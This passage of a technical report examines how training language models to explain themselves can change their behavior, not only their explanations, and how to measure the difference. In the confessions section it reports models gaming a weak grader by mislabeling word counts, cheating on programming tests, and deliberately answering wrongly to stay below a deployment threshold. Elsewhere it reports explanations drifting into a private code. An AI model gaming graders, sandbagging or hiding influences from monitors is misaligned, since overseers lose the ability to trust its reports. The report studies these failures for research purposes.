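| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | User's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | Quiz cues | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes or no | User's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes or no | Quiz cues | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation | User's opinion | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation | Quiz cues | 9% / 1% | 59% / 58% |
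| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation | User's opinion | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation | Quiz cues | 38% / 3% | 70% / 29% |

Training on yes-or-no claims taught both models to distinguish the two kinds of case. Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" almost regardless of the question. Afterward, it was right about the user's opinion in 86% or 87% of cases. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely, but its probabilities separated the cases better than its answers did.

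Both models also improved on new claims from the investigations, including claims about prompts from an automated red-teaming tool that had supplied no training data. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts. The *AUROC* is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one.

A model can succeed at this without observing its own workings. To test whether the models were doing so, the experimenters trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and then trained both again on claims about Llama. A model with access to information about itself that others lack should have learned more than the other model from claims about its own behavior, but neither did. Training seems to have taught the models facts about the target's behavior that another model could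 learn equally well from the same data. An earlier experiment by other researchers, using the same two models and planted hints, did find that models were better at predicting themselves, so the question remains open.

### Why the explanations did worse

The fifth row of the table shows that an admission rate can be misleading. After training on explanations, the smaller model cited the user's opinion as the reason for 84% of the answers that the opinion had changed, up from 1%. But it also cited the opinion for 82% of the answers it would have given anyway, so a reader learns almost nothing from these explanations about whether the opinion mattered. Judged by admission rate alone, this training would look twice as successful as verbalization fine-tuning.

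The larger model's explanations did improve. It attributed its answer correctly in 68% of cases, up from 59%, averaged over both kinds of cue. The task was hard even for Opus, which cited the user's opinion every time the experimenters asked it why the models had given their answers to the Reddit questions.

The experimenters also gave the explanations to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the model's behavior on edited versions of the original prompts. The explanations did not help before training, and afterward they helped only the weakest predictors. The strongest could already predict well from the transcript alone, and a confident but wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

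This test may understate what the models learned, since an explanation can be largely correct without addressing the edit in question. The trained models did name the trigger more often in investigations that had a single clear one. *Would this change your answer?* treats this result as preliminary because the same pipeline generated both the training data and the test.

### Which model the predictions describe

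The experimenters collected the training labels from each model before training it. The model therefore could not improve its score by becoming easier to predict, but its self-descriptions could become outdated if its behavior drifted.

To test whether drift from the original model was limiting the results, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for such drift on ordinary conversations. Its KL divergence from the original was only 0.03, about the same as that caused by storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy predicted its behavior no better than the one trained without a penalty. This would be expected if the models were learning facts about a target rather than observing themselves, because a model can learn such facts equally well whether or not it still behaves like the target.

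The penalty preserved the model's ability to reason before answering. The main training had damaged that ability, so that training changed behavior in at least one respect. The paper reports how well the main models predict but gives no comparable figure for how far their behavior drifted. Guo and colleagues found large drift in their own Qwen3-8B after similar training, though on a narrower set of questions. Finding out how many of the main models' correct predictions still match their behavior would require sampling from them again.

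## How to measure which of the two changed

Researchers have already published most of the measurements needed to tell better explanations from changed behavior, but usually apply only a few to the same model. The procedure below combines them in a way original to this report. It pairs each set of explanations, from before and after training, with each set of answers, then adds six checks.

### Why accuracy misleads

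Suppose a cue changes a model's answer on 35% of questions, and a predictor always guesses "no influence". The predictor is right 65% of the time. If training lowers the influence rate to 15%, the same predictor is right 85% of the time, although no explanation has improved.

A formula shows how large the distortion is. Let *a* be the cue influence rate, *r* the share of influenced answers that the predictor recognizes, and *s* the share of uninfluenced answers that it recognizes. Then

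accuracy = ar + (1 − a)s.

When *a* falls, accuracy rises by (s − r) times the fall. For the predictor that always guesses "no influence", s − r is 100 percentage points, so a 20-point fall in influence adds 20 points of accuracy. With the recognition rates that Hase and Potts report for SNLI after training, the same fall would add only about 2 points. Accuracy is therefore most misleading when explanations are poor, as they usually are before training.

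One partial remedy is to recalculate the new accuracy with the old influence rate. Suppose that *s* stays at 98% while *r* rises from 12% to 40% and the influence rate *a* falls from 35% to 15%. Accuracy rises from 68% to 89%, but at the old influence rate it would be only 78%. By this estimate, about half of the improvement comes from fewer influenced answers.

Like the G-mean, the corrected figure can rise even when the explanations have not improved. This happens if the model stops following the cues it hides but still follows the ones it admits, because the predictor then recognizes a larger share of the remaining influenced answers. To avoid this problem, experimenters have to track individual questions through training.

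### Crossing old and new explanations

Before training, the experimenter saves the target model's explanation for each test question, its answer to that question and its answer to an altered version of the question. After training, the experimenter saves the same three items again. The same frozen predictor then guesses the model's answer to each altered question four times, once for each combination of old or new explanations with old or new answers. For example, it may read a new explanation beside the old answer to the original question, and its guess is correct if it matches the old answer to the altered question. The following accuracies are invented.

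| | Old behavior | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Old explanations | 70% | 78% |
| New explanations | 76% | 85% |

Accuracy rose by 15 points. If we change the explanations first, they add 6 points and the behavior adds the other 9. If we change the behavior first, it adds 8 points and the explanations add 7. Neither order is more correct, so we average the two results. This gives 6.5 points for the explanations and 8.5 for the behavior.

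*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of averaging to find out why a model performs differently on new data when several things about the data have changed. The rule, called the *Shapley value*, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. *ShapShift* (2026) describes later work that uses Shapley values to explain shifts in models' predictions, performance and fairness.

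The two orders differ by only one point here because the new explanations help about equally with old and new behavior. If they helped much more with the new behavior, the orders would differ widely, and the explanations would probably be describing habits the model acquired during training.

The predictor should also guess without any explanation in each column, as in the two-phase test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. If this baseline is 65% for the old behavior and 74% for the new, the gain from the explanation rises from 5 points to 11. Averaging the gains in the same way still attributes 6.5 points to the text, because both explanations in a column have the same baseline. The behavior's share becomes −0.5. The 8.5 points of accuracy attributed to the behavior are therefore a 9-point rise in the baseline, minus half a point because the explanations added slightly less.

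Detecting differences this small requires many questions. With 2,000 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Hase and Potts used 2,000 test questions for most datasets, ran each experiment with five random seeds, and resampled both the questions and the seeds to estimate the uncertainty. Using the same questions in all four cells also helps, because questions that are hard in one cell tend to be hard in the others.

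The table is related to decoupled performative risk, which is the loss of one predictor on the data that another has brought about. Perdomo and colleagues vary the predictor and keep each set of data whole, while the table keeps the predictor fixed and separates the data into explanations and behavior. The frozen predictor's error was 30% on the untrained model. Its performative risk, which is its error on the model trained against it, is 15%. The whole difference is steering, and the two mixed cells can be used to divide it between text and behavior. Those cells are not decoupled risks, because no single target model produced their combinations of text and answers. If the developer also refits the predictor, there are three things to vary, so the table needs eight cells and there are six orders to average.

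### When the reasoning helps cause the answer

The averaging is meaningful only if we know how the explanations and answers affect each other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y from X. In one case, X causes Y and the average of X shifts; in the other, Y causes X and the average of Y shifts. The model's performance changes by the same amount in both cases, but for different reasons. Data alone generally can't show which case applies, so their method requires the user to know what causes what. It also assumes that the causes shift independently.

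When a model explains its answer after giving it, the causal order is clear. If the old and new answers differ, the experimenter can insert the old answer into the conversation and ask the trained model to explain it. The new explanation then refers to the same answer as the old explanation did, although the trained model might not have given that answer itself.

Chain of thought is harder to cross because the reasoning helps produce the answer. In the quiz about Australia's capital, the old reasoning might be based on Sydney's size and end with Sydney, while the new reasoning is based on Canberra being the seat of government and ends with Canberra. If the experimenter combines the new reasoning with the old answer, the transcript contradicts itself, and the predictor's guess means little.

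The simplest solution is to compare explanations only on questions where neither answer changed. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they exchanged explanations between models that had given the same answer to a question. Here the second model is the untrained one. Suppose that correct guesses rise from 700 to 850 out of 1,000. On the 700 questions where both answers stayed the same, they rise from 520 to 570, and on the other 300, they rise from 180 to 280. The 50 extra correct guesses on unchanged questions must come from the text of the explanations. The other 100 came with changed answers, and this method can't separate the effect of the new text from the effect of the new answers. Questions with stable answers may also be the easiest to explain.

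A second solution is to have one model answer from the other's reasoning. In the earlier example where training changed only the mix of reasoning, the share of Sydney answers fell from 59% to 23%. If the old model received the new model's reasoning, it would also answer Sydney 23% of the time. This would show that the behavior changed through the reasoning, so the drop should count as a change in behavior, not just a better explanation.

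The old model may react oddly to reasoning it would never have written. Zhang and colleagues avoid unfamiliar combinations by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones, but this works only if the old data include such examples. If the old model never admits deferring to the user, its data contain no examples of that admission. With any of these methods, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so the two don't change independently. The results therefore show how the two finished models differ, but not what would have happened if training had changed only the reasoning.

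Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the model separately how its answer would change without the cue. They compared the trained model's replies with both its old and its new behavior (the bottom row of the table). In one test, they penalized a Qwen3-8B model for changing its answers. On quiz questions with hints, its replies matched the old behavior 78.5% of the time and the new behavior about 88%. The original model, given a few examples but no training, described its own behavior correctly 14% to 18% of the time across three tasks. Measured against the same old behavior, the replies therefore improved by more than 60 points, although part of that gain may come from learning the format and the most common replies.

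When the old and new behavior called for different replies, the trained model's reply fit the new behavior 79% of the time on the quiz questions, 82% on moral judgments about Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. This is the pattern to expect from honest accounts of changed behavior, which should fit the new behavior better than the old. However, a monitor normally reads the model's reasoning rather than these separate replies, and good replies don't guarantee honest reasoning.

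### Six checks and their blind spots

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks. Measuring what training changed also takes more than one metric, so the table lists six checks to run alongside the crossing.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in answers | Old and new answers differ more often than chance would explain | Which changes make the model easier to predict |
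| Cue influence | The cue changes more or fewer answers than before | Equal numbers of answers that start and stop following the cue |
| Variety of answers | One answer becomes much more common | Changes that leave each answer's share the same |
| Agreement with the predictor's unaided guess | The target model's answers move toward that guess | Whether the target model is conforming or becoming more accurate |
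| Task accuracy | Accuracy rises or falls | New mistakes that offset corrected ones |
| Predictors not used in training | The new explanations don't help them | Errors that all the predictors share |

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some answers will differ after training even if nothing has changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of honesty should allow for this instead of treating a single run as conclusive. In Hase and Potts's experiments, answers varied by chance 4% of the time for gpt-oss-120b and 2.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. Their persuasive cues occasionally pushed a model away from the suggested answer, but this happened less often than chance variation, so they did not rewrite those examples.

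The chance rate can itself change during training. For a question with two options, let *p* be the probability that the old model answers A and *q* the probability that the new model does. Let D be the probability that two separate answers differ. Then

D(old, new) − ½ [D(old, old) + D(new, new)] = (p − q)².

Suppose that training raises the probability of A from 90% to 100%. Two answers from the old model differ 18% of the time, two from the new model never differ, and an old and a new answer differ 10% of the time. Because 10% is below 18%, a comparison with the old model's rate alone would suggest that nothing had changed. Subtracting the average of the old and new models' own rates, 9%, from 10% leaves 1%, which is the square of the 10-point change. An experimenter should therefore sample both models repeatedly. Averaged over many questions, this difference is zero only if none of the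 probabilities changed.

The number of samples limits how small a change an experimenter can detect. In its main tests, *Would this change your answer?* measures behavior with 30 responses to each version of a prompt, so the standard error of the difference between two versions can be as high as 13 percentage points. That is a good reason to leave out effects between 15 and 50 points, as the paper does, but doing so also excludes moderate influences that an honest explanation should mention. The prompt also has to stay the same, because asking for an explanation can itself make a model less accurate, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out.

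Cue influence also has to be recorded for each question, because the overall rate can stay the same while the cue affects different questions. Hase and Potts also separate cues that change a wrong answer to a right one from cues that change a right answer to a wrong one. This distinction matters because a model that has learned to reject only bad advice has changed differently from one that ignores all advice.

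A cue influence rate measures only influences that experimenters planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the experimenters moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Finding such a case costs about $1 to $2 with a strong AI investigator, so a developer could look for unplanted influences before and after training.

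Mayne and colleagues have a way to find which influences a model's explanations describe badly. For each feature of a question, they compare how often an explanation misled all five predictors when that feature changed with how often it did so when the feature stayed the same. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when education level changed and 1.25 times as common when occupation changed. Changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. Repeating this comparison after training would show whether the explanations had improved in general or only for the influences it targeted.

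To check variety, Guo and colleagues sorted the target model's behavior into eight categories, and each kept roughly its original share after training. The model's replies were also accurate both when removing the cue changed the answer and when it did not, which a model that always replied "no change" could not achieve. But the category shares are calculated across many questions, so they don't show whether answers to the same question have become more uniform. Comparing the two models' chance rates can show this.

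To check for conformity, the experimenter can record the predictor's own answer to each altered question before training begins. Questions the predictor gets wrong are the most informative, because a target model that moves toward a wrong answer is not becoming more accurate. Easy questions are much less useful. When Poché and colleagues tested predictors on film reviews, they predicted the correct label almost 100% of the time, whatever explanations they had read.

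Testing with new predictors can reveal a private code, but the predictors need to be different enough. Three of the language models that Poché and colleagues used, from three different developers, agreed on about 85% of their predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Those three showed small gains from explanations, but a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not, and an average over all four would hide that difference. People are a better test of whether an explanation means what it appears to mean, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes them alongside language models.

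Reading a model's internal activations cannot yet replace these checks. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether three tools for interpreting activations helped predictors from three companies judge whether particular edits would change the behavior of two target models. None of the tools improved the predictions. One tool describes activations in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Similar tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual habit. Such habits stand out because they are foreign to the prompt, whereas the causes of ordinary behavior are usually already in it.

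### Reading the results together

The crossing measures how much the text improves prediction, whether or not the text is honest. Leakage therefore needs its own control, like the empty explanation that Poché and colleagues used. The equivalent here is to give the predictor only a forecast, such as "Without the user's remark, I would answer Canberra", and compare its accuracy with its accuracy when given the full explanation. If the two are equal, the rest of the explanation didn't help.

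The experimenter can then make a change that the forecast does not cover, such as replacing the user's remark with a professor's opinion in favor of the other option. An invented quiz rule would fail this test just as a bare forecast would, so someone has to read the explanations to tell an invented reason from leakage.

A single training run can produce several of these outcomes, so comparing results for each type of question or cue is better than relying on one average. The table below gives the most likely interpretation when one outcome dominates. "Other alterations" means changes to the question that differ from those in training.

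| New explanations with old behavior | No-explanation baseline | Predictors not used in training | Other alterations | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve | Stays the same | New explanations help them | New explanations still help | Honest text |
| Little or no improvement | Rises | They predict better even without explanations | Baseline rises if the new habit extends to them | Changed behavior |
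| Predictions improve | Stays the same | New explanations help them | The improvement mostly disappears | Leakage |
| Predictions improve, but only for the predictor used in training | Stays the same | New explanations don't help, or mislead them | New explanations may still help the predictor used in training | Private code |

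## Holding behavior fixed, or changing it on purpose

A developer who can measure what training changed still has to decide what should change. To find out how an existing model makes its decisions, the developer should improve its explanations and leave its behavior alone. A developer who wants a model people can rely on may do better to change the behavior until a simple explanation of it is true.

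### Rewarding only the explanation

One way to protect behavior is to keep the predictor's success out of the reward for the answers. Hase and colleagues did this when they trained a model on their simplified leakage-adjusted score, in a game where the target model and the predictor learn at the same time. Each explanation receives the score

s = α log p(y|x,e) − (1 − α) log p(y|e).

Here p(y|x,e) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the model's actual answer after reading the question and the explanation, and p(y|e) is the probability after reading the explanation alone. The second term penalizes leakage, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α = ½, an explanation scores only 0.02 if the predictor is 98% sure of the answer with the question and 95% sure without it. The score rises to 0.38 if those figures are 85% and 40%. The model therefore scores higher by writing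 explanations that help only a reader who also has the question.

On the commonsense questions, this training cut leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% in a model that explains its answer after choosing it. The predictor's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.7%, as expected when fewer explanations give the answer away. The leakage-adjusted score rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Hase and colleagues tested two models on two datasets, and the adjusted score changed significantly in only one of the four cases. It rose from −15.8 to −10.1 on sentence pairs, for a model that writes its explanation without seeing its answer.

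The model's answers can still drift, because the same network produces the answers and the explanations. Hase and Potts limit this drift by also training on some of the model's current answers. Training for a performatively stable predictor instead of a performatively optimal one would not prevent the drift.

Protecting the answers creates a second weakness. When the answers cannot change to match the predictor, training can change only the explanations, which may become more honest or may turn into a private code. Hase and colleagues had already found that people are better at predicting people and models are better at predicting models, by about 13 percentage points on average. They warn that training the two models together may widen this gap. After the game, the explanations also shared fewer words and phrases with the ones people had written.

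### Confessions

Another approach gives the explanation its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a *confession*, a report that follows the main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting it cheated.

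In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

OpenAI also trained the model with a grader that was easy to fool. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its 11-word opening sentence "(12)", then admitted in its confession that it had missed the required counts. As training continued, the model fooled the grader about its answers more often, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. Eventually it confessed to nearly all of its violations.

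Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happens because honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, it earns more reward on average by cheating. Now suppose a false confession would also fool the grader half the time. An honest confession still earns more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to exactly where it cheated. The argument is weaker when a confession reports no violations, because the grader has to search the whole answer for faults and may miss the same ones again.

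Confessions are also better at reporting what a model did than why it did it. In one test, the prompt warns the model that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. After confession training, the model did worse on this test by the graders' standard. In most of the failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors meant to detect the influence of a hint or a bias, which is close to the task in explanation training. In many cases, these monitors did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

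The method also does not hold behavior fixed. The answers have their own reward and keep changing in response to it, as the word-count experiment shows. Separate rewards only prevent the confession reward from directly affecting the answers. Detecting indirect effects would require comparing the model with a copy trained without confessions. OpenAI trained such a copy, but its announcement gives no figures for how the answers differed.

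### A separate explainer for a frozen model

A developer can rule out changes in the target model by not training it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) freeze the target and fine-tune a second model, the *explainer*, to describe it. In one of their tasks, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer must predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The experimenters obtain the correct prediction by removing the hint and rerunning the target.

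The second task replaces part of the target's internal activity with activity from a different prompt. For example, it might insert activity from "Rome is the capital of" while the target completes "Paris is the capital of". The explainer has to describe how the output changes. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole reply right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of changing internal activity |
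|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained copy said only 8.6% of the time that the hint had changed the answer, although the hint had changed it in roughly half of the cases. A trained copy of the target did better than a different model trained on the same data, which suggests that the copy could use the internal structure it shares with the target. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage for the same pair of models, so the advantage may depend on what the explainer has to describe.

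After training, the explainer is no longer identical to the target, so its accurate explanations describe the model as it was before training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that explaining existing models is more useful. The difference doesn't matter if the developer uses the frozen model for answers and the trained one for explanations. But if the trained model does both, its answers may have drifted, as they did in similar training by Guo and colleagues, and its explanations may no longer match them.

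A developer who keeps two models has to run both, and every update to the target requires new experiments and a new explainer. The explainer is also only as good as those experiments, and Li and colleagues recommend checking its statements against direct tests when the stakes are high.

They also propose the reverse, training a model's behavior to match its explanations. The explanations, they write, "might be normatively correct even if inaccurate as self-descriptions". In other words, a model may describe a good way to decide before it decides that way.

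### Behaving as people expect

Robot planning offers a worked-out version of this choice. A robot that is about to do something surprising can either explain itself or do what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, give an algorithm that weighs the two. The robot has an accurate model of its task, and the person watching it has a different picture. An explanation E is a list of corrections to the person's picture. The algorithm picks the plan π that minimizes

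|E| + α × |C(π) − C*|,

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of the plan to the robot, and C* is the cost of its cheapest plan. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one according to the person's corrected picture. With α = 0, extra cost doesn't matter, and the robot chooses the plan that needs the least explanation. With a large α, it chooses its cheapest plan and explains as much as necessary.

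In one demonstration, a robot has to photograph part of a collapsed building while a commander follows its progress on an old map. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another corridor on the map, which requires correcting the commander only about the blocked route. It can also go through a gap left by a collapsed wall, which is faster but requires three corrections. If clearing the rubble costs 4 units more than taking the gap, the robot clears it when α is below 0.5 and takes the gap when α is above 0.5.

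Chakraborti and colleagues then showed 27 people plans for a mock rescue. The table's first two number columns give their averages. The other columns apply the formula to those averages, which is only a rough illustration because the plans came from different sets of maps.

| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
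| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The best plan is the one with the lowest total, so each plan is best at one of these weights. The plan that fully matched people's expectations had almost three times the cost of the lowest-cost plan. The compromise plan shortened explanations, but people asked for one about as often as with the lowest-cost plan, because both plans looked inefficient on their maps. They asked less often when the robot did what they expected, though still about a third of the time.

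Explanation training involves the same trade-off with fewer safeguards. The robot's designer sets α openly, while in explanation training the balance depends on reward weights and on how easily the explanations and the answers each change. The robot's algorithm also cannot save effort with a false explanation, as a language model can, because its corrections come only from real differences between its own model and the person's. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) extends this balance between communicating and choosing behavior to other measures of interpretability.

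Doing what people expect can make a robot harder to understand. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion *predictable* if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and *legible* if someone who sees it can infer the goal. Their experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

A robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, and an observer thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal. For either cup, the observer expects the arm to start straight ahead 90% of the time, swing out on the side of the chosen cup 9% of the time, and swing out on the other side 1% of the time. If the arm starts straight ahead, as the observer expects, the observer still gives each cup a 50% chance. If it makes the more surprising move of swinging right, the chance that the right-hand cup is the goal rises to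 90%.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limit exaggeration by keeping the robot arm's path within a set distance of what people expect. Exaggeration within that limit made the robot's goal clearer to novice users, but going further confused them and made them less confident about the goal.

Language models can similarly be predictable without being legible. When a cue points to the right answer, a model that works out the answer and a model that follows the cue give the same answer. An observer can tell them apart only from an unexpected answer, such as a wrong one that matches the cue.

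### Choosing a model that is easier to explain

A designer can also make simplicity part of the training objective. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) train medical neural networks to behave like small decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. They fit a tree that reproduces the network's predictions and calculate the average number of questions needed per patient. They multiply this average by an adjustable factor and add it to the network's prediction error, so training favors networks that a short tree can imitate. Because fitting a tree gives no gradient, they train a small second network to estimate the average from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of that estimate.

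This method, *tree regularization*, deliberately changes what the network predicts. The argument for it is that many networks predict about equally well, so some may be much easier to explain with little loss of accuracy. On records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the method raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.1 over standard penalties when the trees used only 2 to 10 questions. That is a clear advantage where people need to follow each step by hand, though longer trees could still allow better predictions.

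On the sepsis and HIV tasks, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of cases, so a doctor who relied on a tree would be wrong about the network's prediction for 7% to 19% of patients. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) describes a later method that uses separate trees for different groups of cases when one tree fits a network poorly.

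An explainable network can still be wrong. A sepsis specialist found one tree sensible because it predicted the need for a ventilator from measures of breathing. But another tree predicted a high risk of death for some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk for others whose organs were failing. Making the network simpler exposed this odd rule but did not correct it, and Wu and colleagues took the rule as a clue that something missing from the data had affected training.

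### Living up to a description

People also change their behavior to fit what they have said about themselves. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that this is a normal part of having a mind that others can understand. In *Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015), she argues that people become understandable to one another by learning and following shared norms for what it makes sense to believe, want and do. She rejects the view that they understand one another mainly by detecting hidden mental states.

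She uses chess as her model. Two players can read each other's intentions because both have learned the same rules and strategies. When one makes a nonsensical move, the other assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than looking for private rules that could explain the move. The two then work out who should adjust.

McGeer (2007) applies a related idea to self-knowledge in what she calls the *agency model*. People's statements about themselves have authority partly because people can make them true. When someone says she is patient, her statement is partly a commitment, because she may hold her temper to live up to it and her friends may remind her of it if she doesn't.

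This gives some support to training a model's behavior to match its explanations, but the comparison has an important limit. A person who notices a conflict between her words and her conduct can change the conduct or take back the words, and other people can argue with her choice. Training that rewards agreement between the two gives the same reward for either change. A commitment also applies only from the moment someone makes it, so the woman was still impatient last year even if she starts to control her temper today.

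### A lender that claims to ignore postcodes

An invented case shows why both points matter. A lender uses a language model to decide on loan applications. Every refusal letter states that the model considered income, debts and payment history, and that the applicant's postcode played no part. The lender has forbidden the use of postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. An auditor reruns 1,000 past applications with only the postcode changed, and 120 decisions change.

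The lender could train the model to write honest letters. Applicants would then learn that their address had counted against them and could challenge the decision, but the model would keep breaking the rule. Changing the model's decisions to make the original claim true is clearly better for future applicants, because the claim describes how the lender ought to decide, whether or not the model ever decided that way.

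Retraining doesn't help people the lender has already turned down. If the auditor repeats the test on the retrained model, no decisions change, and the new letters read exactly like the old ones. If the lender has deleted the old model, nobody can work out which applicants it refused because of their address. The lender can avoid this by keeping the old weights, applications and letters, which are also needed to compare the old and new explanations.

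An ordinary reward for predictability would push the model toward this kind of silent repair. Suppose, in the toy model of cue influence and admission, that the postcode affects 12% of decisions and the model never admits this in its letters. The reward then pushes the model about eight times as strongly toward ignoring the postcode as toward admitting its influence. If influence and admission change in proportion to these pushes, the model will have learned to admit the postcode's role in less than 1% of the decisions it affects by the time the postcode stops mattering. If a later update made the postcode matter again, the model would conceal its influence in more than 99% of the affected letters.

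The new claim could also be true but misleading. Suppose the model stops using the postcode but starts weighing the applicant's school, which depends largely on where they grew up. Changing the postcode alone no longer affects the decision, yet the model still turns down people from the same districts. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare refusal rates among applicants with similar finances from different districts, or change several related details at once.

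Sometimes a lender should not have claimed that its model ignores the postcode. For a mortgage, the postcode helps to estimate what the house is worth and whether it might flood. If using it this way prevents 20 bad loans in every 1,000, making the model ignore it altogether would lose that benefit. It is better to use the postcode to assess the house but not the borrower, and to say so in the letter. The lender can separate these uses only if it first has an accurate explanation of how the current model uses the postcode.

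Training a model's behavior to match its explanations can also make the behavior worse. If the letters had included the claim that people from a certain district are bad risks, the same training would teach the model to reject them more consistently. A match between explanations and behavior doesn't show that either is acceptable, so someone other than the model has to decide which of its claims it should be trained to act on.

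The lender might be able to learn about the current model without changing it by asking for a confession. Ignoring the postcode is an explicit instruction, so the confession would have to cover whether the model followed it. However, the model may not be able to detect whether it did, and confessions were often a poor guide to the influence of hints and biases.

The lender could instead freeze the loan model and train an explainer. Suppose the explainer is right 87% of the time both when the postcode mattered and when it did not, roughly the accuracy Li and colleagues reached in detecting changes caused by hints. Among the 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 104 of the 120 affected decisions but wrongly flag about 114 of the other 880, so more than half of its warnings would be false. For a single known factor such as the postcode, the lender would do better to rerun every application.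 An explainer would be more useful for screening hundreds of possible factors with less computation, and the lender could then test the suspicious ones directly.

The lender therefore has reason to improve the explanations first while the decisions stay fixed, then decide which uses of the postcode are acceptable, and only then retrain the decisions. Experiments have not settled whether the explanations would stay honest after that retraining. Turpin and colleagues trained one copy of a model to mention cues and another to ignore them, so their results don't show whether a single model trained to do first one and then the other would still mention a new cue that influenced it.
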